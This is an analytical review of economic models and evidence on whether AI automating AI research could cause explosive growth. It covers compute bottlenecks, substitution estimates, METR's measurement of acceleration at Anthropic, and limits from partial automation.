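Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ))/growth of output.

In the historical scenario, this is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or just under 1. Raising σ to 0.5 gives 1.3, and lowering it to 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor reports from a later version, gives about 0.9. Growth therefore explodes at some plausible values of σ and levels off at others. But explosive growth is not fast straight away. In the computer scenario, Φ is about 2 and the explosion still takes some 40 years.

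### New ways to do the remaining tasks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve machines on all tasks in a set pattern, whereas real inventors would concentrate on the tasks that hold output back. Ethiraj's study of personal computers supports this, since makers did shift their research towards the constraint. But firms have always had a reason to automate their most expensive tasks, so the historical rate of 1.7% a year already reflects that incentive. Directed research would change the forecast only if AI made it more successful than before.

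AI might do so by making ideas easier to find, which Coey also suggests. Jones and Tonetti assume that each time the stock of ideas doubles, a further percentage gain takes eight times as much research. If AI reduced this to four times as much, Φ in the historical scenario would rise from about 0.95 to 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. When Coey wrote in March 2026, the evidence for this effect of AI was mostly anecdotal. The forecast is very sensitive to the eightfold assumption, and historical data cannot show whether it will continue to hold.

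Coey would also separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so that AI could improve itself without waiting for the whole economy to grow and pay for more research. AI could then progress much faster than it does in the model, but the ceiling would remain as long as AI could do only some of the economy's tasks. Coey's proposal to add "digital workers", a new kind of labour that investment can multiply, has a similar limit. The model already treats people and machines as perfect substitutes within a task, so digital workers would amount to a faster-growing supply of machines for computer work. They would relieve the shortage of labour only in tasks they could do.

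Coey's more fundamental objection is that the model assigns each task to either a person or a machine, with no help from the other. Many people now work with AI, and a nurse with a good diagnostic tool may do better than either alone. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually depends on how fast people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. If better tools raised that to 3%, long-run growth would also be 3%. Coey has not built a model with any of these changes, and admits that suggesting them is much easier than modeling them.

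People can also redesign a process so that it no longer needs a task, as Holley did when he gave the Bessemer converter a removable bottom. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task but keep the list of tasks fixed. Bayesian Investor suggests that the tasks hardest to automate, such as dementia care and professional sport, may not be necessary for industrial expansion. If so, the output of chips, robots and electricity could grow very fast even while the cost of care held back GDP. A low limit on GDP therefore does not imply an equally low limit on the industries that AI development depends on.

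### Uneven progress among suppliers

Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks are complements and work out the consequences. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson tested a similar idea empirically. They argue that an industry innovates more slowly when its suppliers improve at very different rates, because a new product may need several better inputs at once.

In the 2024 version of the study, Acemoglu and colleagues examined 462 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007. For each five-year period, they compared an industry's TFP growth with the average of its suppliers' TFP growth and with the variance, which measures how unevenly the suppliers improved. Suppliers from which the industry bought more got more weight. Suppose two industries each buy equal amounts from two suppliers. The first industry's suppliers both raise their TFP by 5%, while one of the second's raises it by 15% and the other's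 falls by 5%. The average is 5% in both cases, but the main estimate implies that the second industry's TFP would grow about 0.7 percentage points less over the five years.

Lagging suppliers seem to hold industries back, as the theory predicts. For a given average rate of improvement across its suppliers, an industry grew faster when its slowest suppliers improved more, and more slowly when its fastest suppliers pulled further ahead. Computers, storage devices and semiconductors were among the leaders between 1997 and 2007, while pharmaceuticals, basic chemicals and turbine generators were among the main bottlenecks. The industries that uneven improvement among suppliers held back most included makers of surgical instruments, gas engines and industrial valves.

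A correlation like this could also arise because an event such as a recession affected an industry and its suppliers together. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used productivity in France, Germany and the United Kingdom to predict how evenly American suppliers would improve, and kept only the predicted part of the variation. This should remove the influence of events that affected only the United States. The estimated effect barely changed, from −0.88 to −0.90, but it became much less precise, and the European figures were rather weak predictors. The result could also still reflect events that hit the same industries in every country.

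Other checks supported the result. Uneven progress among an industry's suppliers over the next five years did not predict the industry's growth over the current five, so the link does not seem to come from a long-running trend. The effect remained without computers and electronics, though its estimate was again less precise. Patents showed a similar pattern, as a field tended to produce fewer new patents when the fields it cited were advancing unevenly.

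Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that uneven improvement among suppliers had a large total effect. If suppliers had improved no more unevenly than in 1977–87, manufacturing TFP would have grown by 6.5% in 1997–2007 instead of 3.3%, apparently measured over five years. That would still have been a mild slowdown, though in an April 2023 draft they had calculated that growth would have been faster than in either earlier decade. They also estimate that growth would have been 0.6 percentage points higher if the ten fastest-improving industries had improved slightly less and the slower half slightly more, keeping the average the same. They call these magnitudes suggestive and "far from definitive".

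Fernald and Piga (2023) argue in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, published alongside the study, that the study's main dataset looks very different from other productivity data. Other data show US productivity growth slowing after the early 1970s, speeding up in the mid-1990s and slowing again in the mid-2000s, and the study does not explain these changes. The speed-up is hard to reconcile with the theory because it came while computers and electronics were advancing much faster than other industries.

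Correcting some oddities in the data made the harmful effect of uneven progress among suppliers stronger, if anything. But when Fernald and Piga repeated the analysis with better data on fewer, broader industries, uneven progress seemed, if anything, to help growth. Broad categories could hide a bottleneck by averaging a slow supplier with a fast one. This might explain why the harmful effect disappeared, but it does not obviously explain why uneven progress seemed to help. Fernald and Piga conclude that the harm from unbalanced innovation is an "intriguing conjecture" that remains unproven.

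Acemoglu and colleagues predict that productivity in the whole economy should take off if the lagging industries catch up, a forecast they call "perhaps even rash", according to Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*. Later data could test this prediction. A takeoff could have many causes, so it would be better evidence for their theory if it began in the industries that buy most from the suppliers that caught up.

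## Whether computing power limits AI research done by AI

A software intelligence explosion would be an extreme case of uneven supply, because AI systems would give a laboratory far more cognitive labour (the thinking part of research) while its stock of chips stayed the same.

Machine learning researchers can seldom tell from theory whether a change to a training method will help, so they train models with and without it and compare the results, which uses compute. More researchers, or smarter ones, could choose better experiments and waste less compute on mistakes. But once they were making the best possible use of the available chips, adding more researchers would not help. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance would take more experiments than the last. If this is right, AI progress on a fixed number of chips would speed up for a while and then slow down.

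The researcher Tom Davidson considers this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion and tries to answer it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025).

Automated researchers also need chips to run on, and a chip running an AI researcher is not available for that researcher's experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

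### A ceiling on speed

Davidson states the objection with the CES formula. The inputs are cognitive labour and compute, and the output is the pace of software progress. The research group Epoch AI had earlier made the same argument using an estimate from US manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital was about 0.7, or ρ about −0.4. For a negative ρ and equal weights, the ceiling with unlimited labour is

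maximum speed-up = 2^(−1/ρ).

This is how much faster software would improve on today's chips:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

Davidson read economists' estimates of ρ as ranging from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and about 100. Epoch AI thought that a ρ of −0.4 would end a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

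The larger increases in labour are plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day, so the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

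The equal weights matter more than Davidson suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Giving labour a weight of a third instead of a half lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

### More experiments from the same chips

One of Davidson's main replies is that research needs experiments, not compute itself. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can train twice as many of those models. A software explosion would then increase the number of experiments as well as the amount of research labor, whereas the objection assumed that the number of experiments was fixed.

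A sceptic can answer that the experiments worth running get bigger as algorithms improve. Suppose a laboratory's largest training run takes 100 units of compute, and a test must be 1% of that size to be informative. With 300 units for research, the laboratory can run 300 tests. If algorithms become twice as efficient, it could repeat the old tests for half a unit each, but it will also use the better algorithms to train a better model in its largest run, which will still take 100 units. A test at 1% of that size still takes one unit, so the laboratory can still run only 300 informative tests.

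Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller tests, and that the laboratory could run 3,000 tests if 0.1% of full size were good enough. Chan and colleagues agree that some extrapolation from very small scales already works, but say researchers may learn little from small tests about what works at ever larger scales.

Davidson also answers with historical evidence. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier tests. If these tests had been the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

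This is a good argument against a strict limit, but it relies on measurements of software progress that may be misleading. Epoch AI warns that much of the measured progress may come from better data and a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If so, bigger training runs produced some of the gains that people credit to research.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model:

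capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. Real algorithms are unlikely to behave so starkly. But even a milder version of this effect would hold back a software explosion, and it would do so even if experiments were free.

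### Estimates taken from factories

Davidson also doubts that estimates of ρ from other industries apply to AI research. Economists typically estimate it from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while a software explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Davidson calls such an extrapolation "truly heroic". He is right, but the true ceiling could be either lower or higher than the formula gives. Even without the formula, a sceptic can argue that researchers have to test their ideas.

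Factory data show the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the median one. That is already slightly above the ceiling for unlimited labour at a ρ of −0.4, so either the guess is too high or that ρ is too low for AI research. Eight guesses are weak evidence, though. Part of a top researcher's advantage probably comes from choosing experiments well, and that advantage shrinks once everyone chooses well.

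Substitution also gets easier with time. Factories take years or decades to reorganise, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. A sceptic would reply that the systems would first have to run experiments to find out which ways of working need little compute. Factories could also buy new machines as they reorganised, whereas a software explosion by definition happens without additional hardware.

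In theory, thinking could completely replace the compute used to run an experiment, because enough AI systems could work through the arithmetic themselves. Davidson offers this only as a point of principle. The AI systems run on chips, so reasoning through the arithmetic would use far more compute than running the experiment.

Davidson's own view of ρ depends heavily on imagining that trillions of superintelligent researchers joined an AI company today. They could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early and improve every layer of the software. Davidson finds it implausible that they would speed up progress less than tenfold, so he rules out any ρ below about −0.3, and he somewhat doubts that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed-up. Some of the improvements he lists have limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if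 the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, perfecting it can only double its speed.

There may also be several routes to better AI. Developers might extrapolate from small tests, build better tools around existing models, or have models produce their own training data. The compute objection works only if compute limits all of these routes. This is a strong reply to the claim that a software explosion is impossible, but a weaker reason to expect one, because a route that needs little compute may lead to only modest gains.

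Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would then make little difference in the early stages. The table partly supports this. With ten times the labour, progress is 2.8 times faster if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 times faster if ρ is 0. With a thousand times the labour, the gap is already large, with progress 10 times faster in the first case and 32 times faster in the second.

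In April 2025, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40% after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defined it as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that software has recently made training between 3 and 10 times more efficient each year. At those rates, five orders of magnitude would take between five and ten and a half years, so reaching them within one year would require average progress roughly five to ten times as fast. With a ceiling of 5.7, this would be possible only if the recent rate was at the high end of the estimates and ideas hardly got harder to find.

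### Returns to research effort

Even without a ceiling, an explosion requires AI systems to add research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe the contest with a standard equation. If A is the quality of software and E is research effort,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra effort at any one time produces more. Once AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to the quality of the software, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises over time if the *returns to research effort*, r = λ/β, are above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

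Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so the first two include values at which progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues use the average estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to work out how fast progress might accelerate. Each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks.

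A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, although duplicated work should keep the increase below twofold. Most likely, compute grew along with the number of researchers and accounted for part of the progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias r upwards. The timetable also depends on the sizes of λ and β. Halving both would leave r unchanged, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

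The bias could be large enough to change the conclusion. Suppose compute accounts for 45% of research effort and grew as fast as the number of researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, r would then be 55% of its estimated value, and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.66 to 1.05.

Other errors may make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools. They also count researchers without allowing for the possibility that one brilliant researcher could achieve what no number of mediocre ones could. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published papers in a field, which could bias their estimate of r in either direction.

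### What four laboratories bought

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure σ in AI research. It estimates σ from how laboratories changed their mix of compute and staff as prices changed. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a laboratory with a σ of 2.5 will use nearly six times as much compute per researcher, while one with a σ of 0.5 will use only 41% more.

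Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the CES formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The baseline version combines labour with compute. The other combines labour with the number of experiments that a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models, so each experiment requires more compute as those models grow.

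| | Labour and compute | Labour and frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error from simulations | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Interpretation | Easy substitutes | Almost perfect complements |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two versions differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive. Over the same years, labour's share of spending fell. If the relevant input is compute, laboratories shifted their spending towards an input that was getting cheaper, as they would if it were a good substitute for labour. If it is frontier-scale experiments, the shift was towards an input that was getting more expensive, which would be expected if labour could not replace it.

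Whitfill and Wu also worked out when AI research on fixed chips would produce explosive growth. In terms of r and β, the conditions are:

- **σ above 1:** r has to be above 1.
- **σ equal to 1:** r multiplied by labour's weight in the formula has to be above 1.
- **σ below 1:** β has to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, since it would mean that human researchers alone could produce an explosion. An explosion is therefore possible under their baseline estimate and very unlikely under the other.

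"Explosive" here means growth whose rate rises without limit. A σ below 1 still allows a large burst of progress before limited compute ends the acceleration. At a ρ of −0.2, for example, software could improve up to 32 times faster than today. The burst might be large enough to meet Davidson's definition, so a low σ does not settle whether AI could advance very quickly for a year.

The study's main weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They relied on a report by The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the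 regression, which helps explain why that version accounts for 98% of the variation in the data.

A ratio that was wrong but constant would not affect σ. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The earlier and later figures may define experiments differently, but they are so far apart that there is little reason to be confident the ratio stayed the same for ten years. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements and similar sources. Cunningham's paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes their findings as inconclusive.

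### Who does the research in 2026

According to newer figures from Anthropic, reported by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The figures show that AI is taking over the work, but they don't measure how much this speeds up the work or how much compute it uses. Chan and colleagues say the evidence on whether compute will become a bottleneck is mixed, and they ask for more data.

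Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI could already keep its own progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. They calculated that for this to happen, each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, estimates of how much AI sped up engineering work were not clearly above zero. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold speed-up. Going from no speed-up to a fourfold one over 16 points is a gain of about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the required 15%.

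So the feedback was still too weak, and the factor of four is probably an overestimate. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to be worth more than earlier ones. They also had almost no direct evidence on how much each point adds to research effort, so their comparison is rough.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and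 falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (about 2^0.8). METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check either judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

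Training compute is only part of what a laboratory uses, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the compute available for experiments probably grew as well. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, each extra chip for testing their ideas became more valuable, so the company had a strong reason to add chips. Tadepalli uses the formula

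pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If effective labour and research compute both double, the pace of progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. After accounting for growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration at under half rather than 80%. AI labour alone would then speed up progress by a factor of less than 1.4.

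Tadepalli's reasoning about incentives is persuasive, but a company's reason to buy chips is weaker evidence than a record of how it used them. Chips were not scarce in the way the theory of a software explosion assumes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding theirs even faster.

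Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to isolate the effect of labour using the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa presents this as a personal view, and others at METR disagree with it. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling labour without adding chips makes progress 1.46 times as fast.

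The distinction between labour and compute also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress has to be twice as fast as before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra thought METR's findings already met this test. Tadepalli's argument makes it harder to establish that AI is plausibly the cause.

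Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that a speed-up of about two times from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. He adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he had always thought more likely, and that he changed his view on this point only slightly.

The CES formula shows why he was right not to change it much. With equal weights and fixed chips, making progress 1.7 times faster takes 2.9 times the labour if ρ is 0, 3.3 times if it is −0.4 and 5.7 times if it is −1. All three increases are believable, and nobody has measured effective labour well enough to choose between them. A 1.7-fold speed-up is therefore compatible with a ρ of 0, where extra labour can speed up progress without limit, and with a ρ of −1, where it can at most double the pace.

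### What falling loss can measure

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports measurements of how well the company's models predict text they have not seen. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between for the next piece of text, so lower is better. Its logarithm is the *pretraining loss*.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the loss of 13 models on text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by 2% a year and is now falling by 14%. The second trend covers less than a year, so a few models strongly influence it.

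The curve does not separate the effects of AI labour from those of compute. Loss falls when a laboratory trains on more chips, finds better data or improves its algorithms, and either people or AI may make these improvements. To separate them, researchers would need to know how much compute each model used and whether people or AI developed its methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who believes that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from using more of it.

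Human researchers can also find ways to use compute more efficiently. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a large improvement on its predecessors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify came from human research, which the company confirmed by interviewing the people involved. More training compute was probably another cause.

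Loss also doesn't capture all progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining loss was about the same, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds that openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity (a measure calculated from loss) still improve about half as fast as the best openly available models overall. A sevenfold speedup in reducing loss therefore does not mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast.

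### An experiment that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues suggest directly testing how well labour replaces compute. A laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they propose using AI labour instead. The laboratory could also ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, which would be even cheaper.

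An experiment would have to change the amount of labour a lot to reveal much about a ceiling. With equal weights on labour and chips, doubling a team's labour while its chips stay fixed makes it 41% faster if the substitution parameter ρ is 0 and 33% faster if ρ is −1, a difference that chance could easily hide. Ten times the labour would make the team 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 1.8 times as fast if ρ is −1. Laboratories could make a change that large by running ten times as many AI agents, whereas few could hire ten times as many people for an experiment.

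## Tasks that resist automation and work that cannot be done in parallel

Running ten times as many AI agents speeds up a laboratory only if the agents can do the work that is holding it up and can divide that work among themselves. Either condition could fail even with plenty of chips for experiments, because some tasks may still need a person and some can't start until earlier ones finish.

### The last 1% of tasks

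Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of essays arguing that AI could automate scientific and technological progress and speed it up dramatically. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he says the weakest part of his case is the possibility that AI will automate only 99% of the work. For example, AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for a regulator's approval. The remaining 1% could then hold back everything else. Experts who forecast when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people may be imagining machines that do almost every task, and those machines could have a much smaller effect.

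Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang make the same argument in The Gradient, citing an analogy by the economist Matt Clancy. He says invention has become like a class project in which each student does one part and nobody can leave until everyone has finished. He concludes that if we cannot automate everything, "we get no acceleration at all".

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) applies the argument to AI that improves itself and argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. By Amdahl's law, if nine-tenths of an algorithm's processes can get faster and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. Thorstad expects bottlenecks in software because researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for so long that there may be little left to gain. He also expects them in hardware because improving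 it requires mines, factories and large amounts of energy.

The point about software now looks weak, since recent estimates suggest that training becomes 3 to 10 times more efficient each year. The point about hardware is stronger, but it doesn't apply to an intelligence explosion that uses only existing chips.

By the same arithmetic, if 1% of the work stays as slow as before, automating the rest can still make the whole process up to 100 times as fast, which would fit a century of progress into a year. Clancy's "no acceleration" describes the long run, when the automated work takes almost no time and progress can speed up further only if the remaining work does.

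It also matters whether the 1% is a share of the tasks or of the time they take. A regulator's approval may be one task among hundreds, but if it takes six months of a two-year project, automating everything else makes the project at most four times as fast.

Ramani and Wang say the most common reply they hear is that AI could first automate AI research and then solve the other problems. They answer that automating AI research faces many of the same hurdles, and that it may be impossible to build an intelligence that can solve everything else without solving everything else first. This answer is less convincing for AI research than for the wider economy. Their examples of hurdles include tying shoelaces, which an AI system does not need to do to write code or plan a training run. By August 2026, AI was already doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision,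 still far from 99%.

Karnofsky himself replies that AI might only have to automate the development of computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, rather than the whole economy. These could supply the energy, materials and computing power to build more of themselves. This is a much smaller set of activities, but most of them involve physical work and experiments, and Karnofsky admits he has not shown in detail how AI could automate them.

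### How far partial automation could go

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the Aghion, Jones and Jones model, calculates how much faster research would go at different levels of automation. In the paper's model, the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how easily one task can make up for another. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to get the fastest progress.

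Suppose machines now do a share γ of the tasks and receive a share s of the spending. They then become m times as productive and take over more tasks, so that people keep only a fraction h of the tasks they do today. The immediate change in the pace of research is

speed-up = [m^(−(1−σ)) × s × (1 − h(1 − γ))/γ + h(1 − s)]^(−1/(1−σ)).

Inside the brackets, the first term represents the tasks done by machines and the second represents those done by people. Better machines shrink the first term, and automation shrinks the second. When m is unlimited, the first term disappears and the human tasks set a ceiling.

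In Jones's main example, machines do half of the tasks for a third of the spending, and σ is 0.5, so the exponent outside the brackets is −2. If machines take over 90% of today's human tasks and become unlimitedly productive, the brackets contain 0.1 × 2/3 = 1/15, and research goes 15² = 225 times as fast. The formula gives these speed-ups for other cases:

| Share of today's human tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as now | Machines 10 times as productive | Unlimited productivity |
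|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| 99% | 2.2 | 21 | 22,500 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | No ceiling |

Automating the last 1% of tasks hardly matters unless machines become enormously productive. If they are ten times as productive as now, it raises the speed-up only from a factor of 21 to 22.5. If they are 10,000 times as productive, the increase is from about 5,700 to 22,500. Karnofsky's worry therefore applies mainly to forecasts of extreme acceleration. Making research ten times as fast, Jones's threshold for "transformative AI", requires automating a little over half of today's human tasks.

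Below that level, greater intelligence cannot make up for the missing automation. In Jones's example, if people still had to do half of the tasks they do today, even unlimited intelligence could make research at most nine times as fast. That limit would apply even to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined.

The table may also overstate the gains, because research machines include microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings as well as computers. If AI accounts for only half of the tasks machines do now and takes over no new ones, unlimited intelligence makes research 1.44 times as fast instead of 2.25 times. Jones therefore expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software than in drug development or particle physics.

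As evidence that σ is about 0.5 in research, Jones cites his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated σ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found about that value in the median field. But the study looked at differences between the people in a team, and replacing people with machines might work differently. Jones also points out that his computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. The contrast is good evidence that some research tasks hold back others, but it doesn't show whether σ is 0.5, 0.2 or 0.7.

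### A human share that keeps shrinking

The table gives the immediate speed-up when AI improves. Over a longer period, research slows as ideas get harder to find, but better AI may speed it up by automating more tasks. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a reply to sceptics of explosive growth, accepts that the task with the slowest productivity growth sets the long-run pace in standard models, but argues that partial automation can still have a large temporary effect.

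A stronger reply is that progress could keep accelerating if the set of tasks left to humans kept shrinking fast enough. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips would then help run the software. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second, economic loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

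Two sectors that could not sustain an explosion separately may be able to do so together. Suppose a doubling of software quality supplies 80% of the extra research effort needed to double it again in the same time, and 30% of the extra effort needed for hardware. A doubling of hardware supplies 50% of the extra effort for hardware and 40% of the extra effort for software. Each sector would slow down on its own because it supplies less than 100% of what it needs. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares that the sectors supply to themselves, and c₁₂ and c₂₁ the shares they supply to each other, growth accelerates when

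(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) < c₁₂ × c₂₁.

Here the left side is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so growth accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that improvements shared between organisations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even if no single organisation's research is.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it does not address the objection about the last 1%. Their more relevant finding is that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if tasks are automated fast enough.

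Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how fast is fast enough in a laboratory with a fixed number of researchers and chips. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

Suppose the laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 900 more, and σ is 0.5. If AI can do half of the tasks, the laboratory achieves as much as 360 human researchers. Making the AI ten times as efficient raises this only to 396, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can instead do 90% of the tasks at its original efficiency, the laboratory achieves as much as 1,000 researchers. Automating more tasks would then add nothing, because it would only spread the same chips over more tasks. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and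 is also ten times as efficient, the laboratory achieves as much as about 5,300 researchers.

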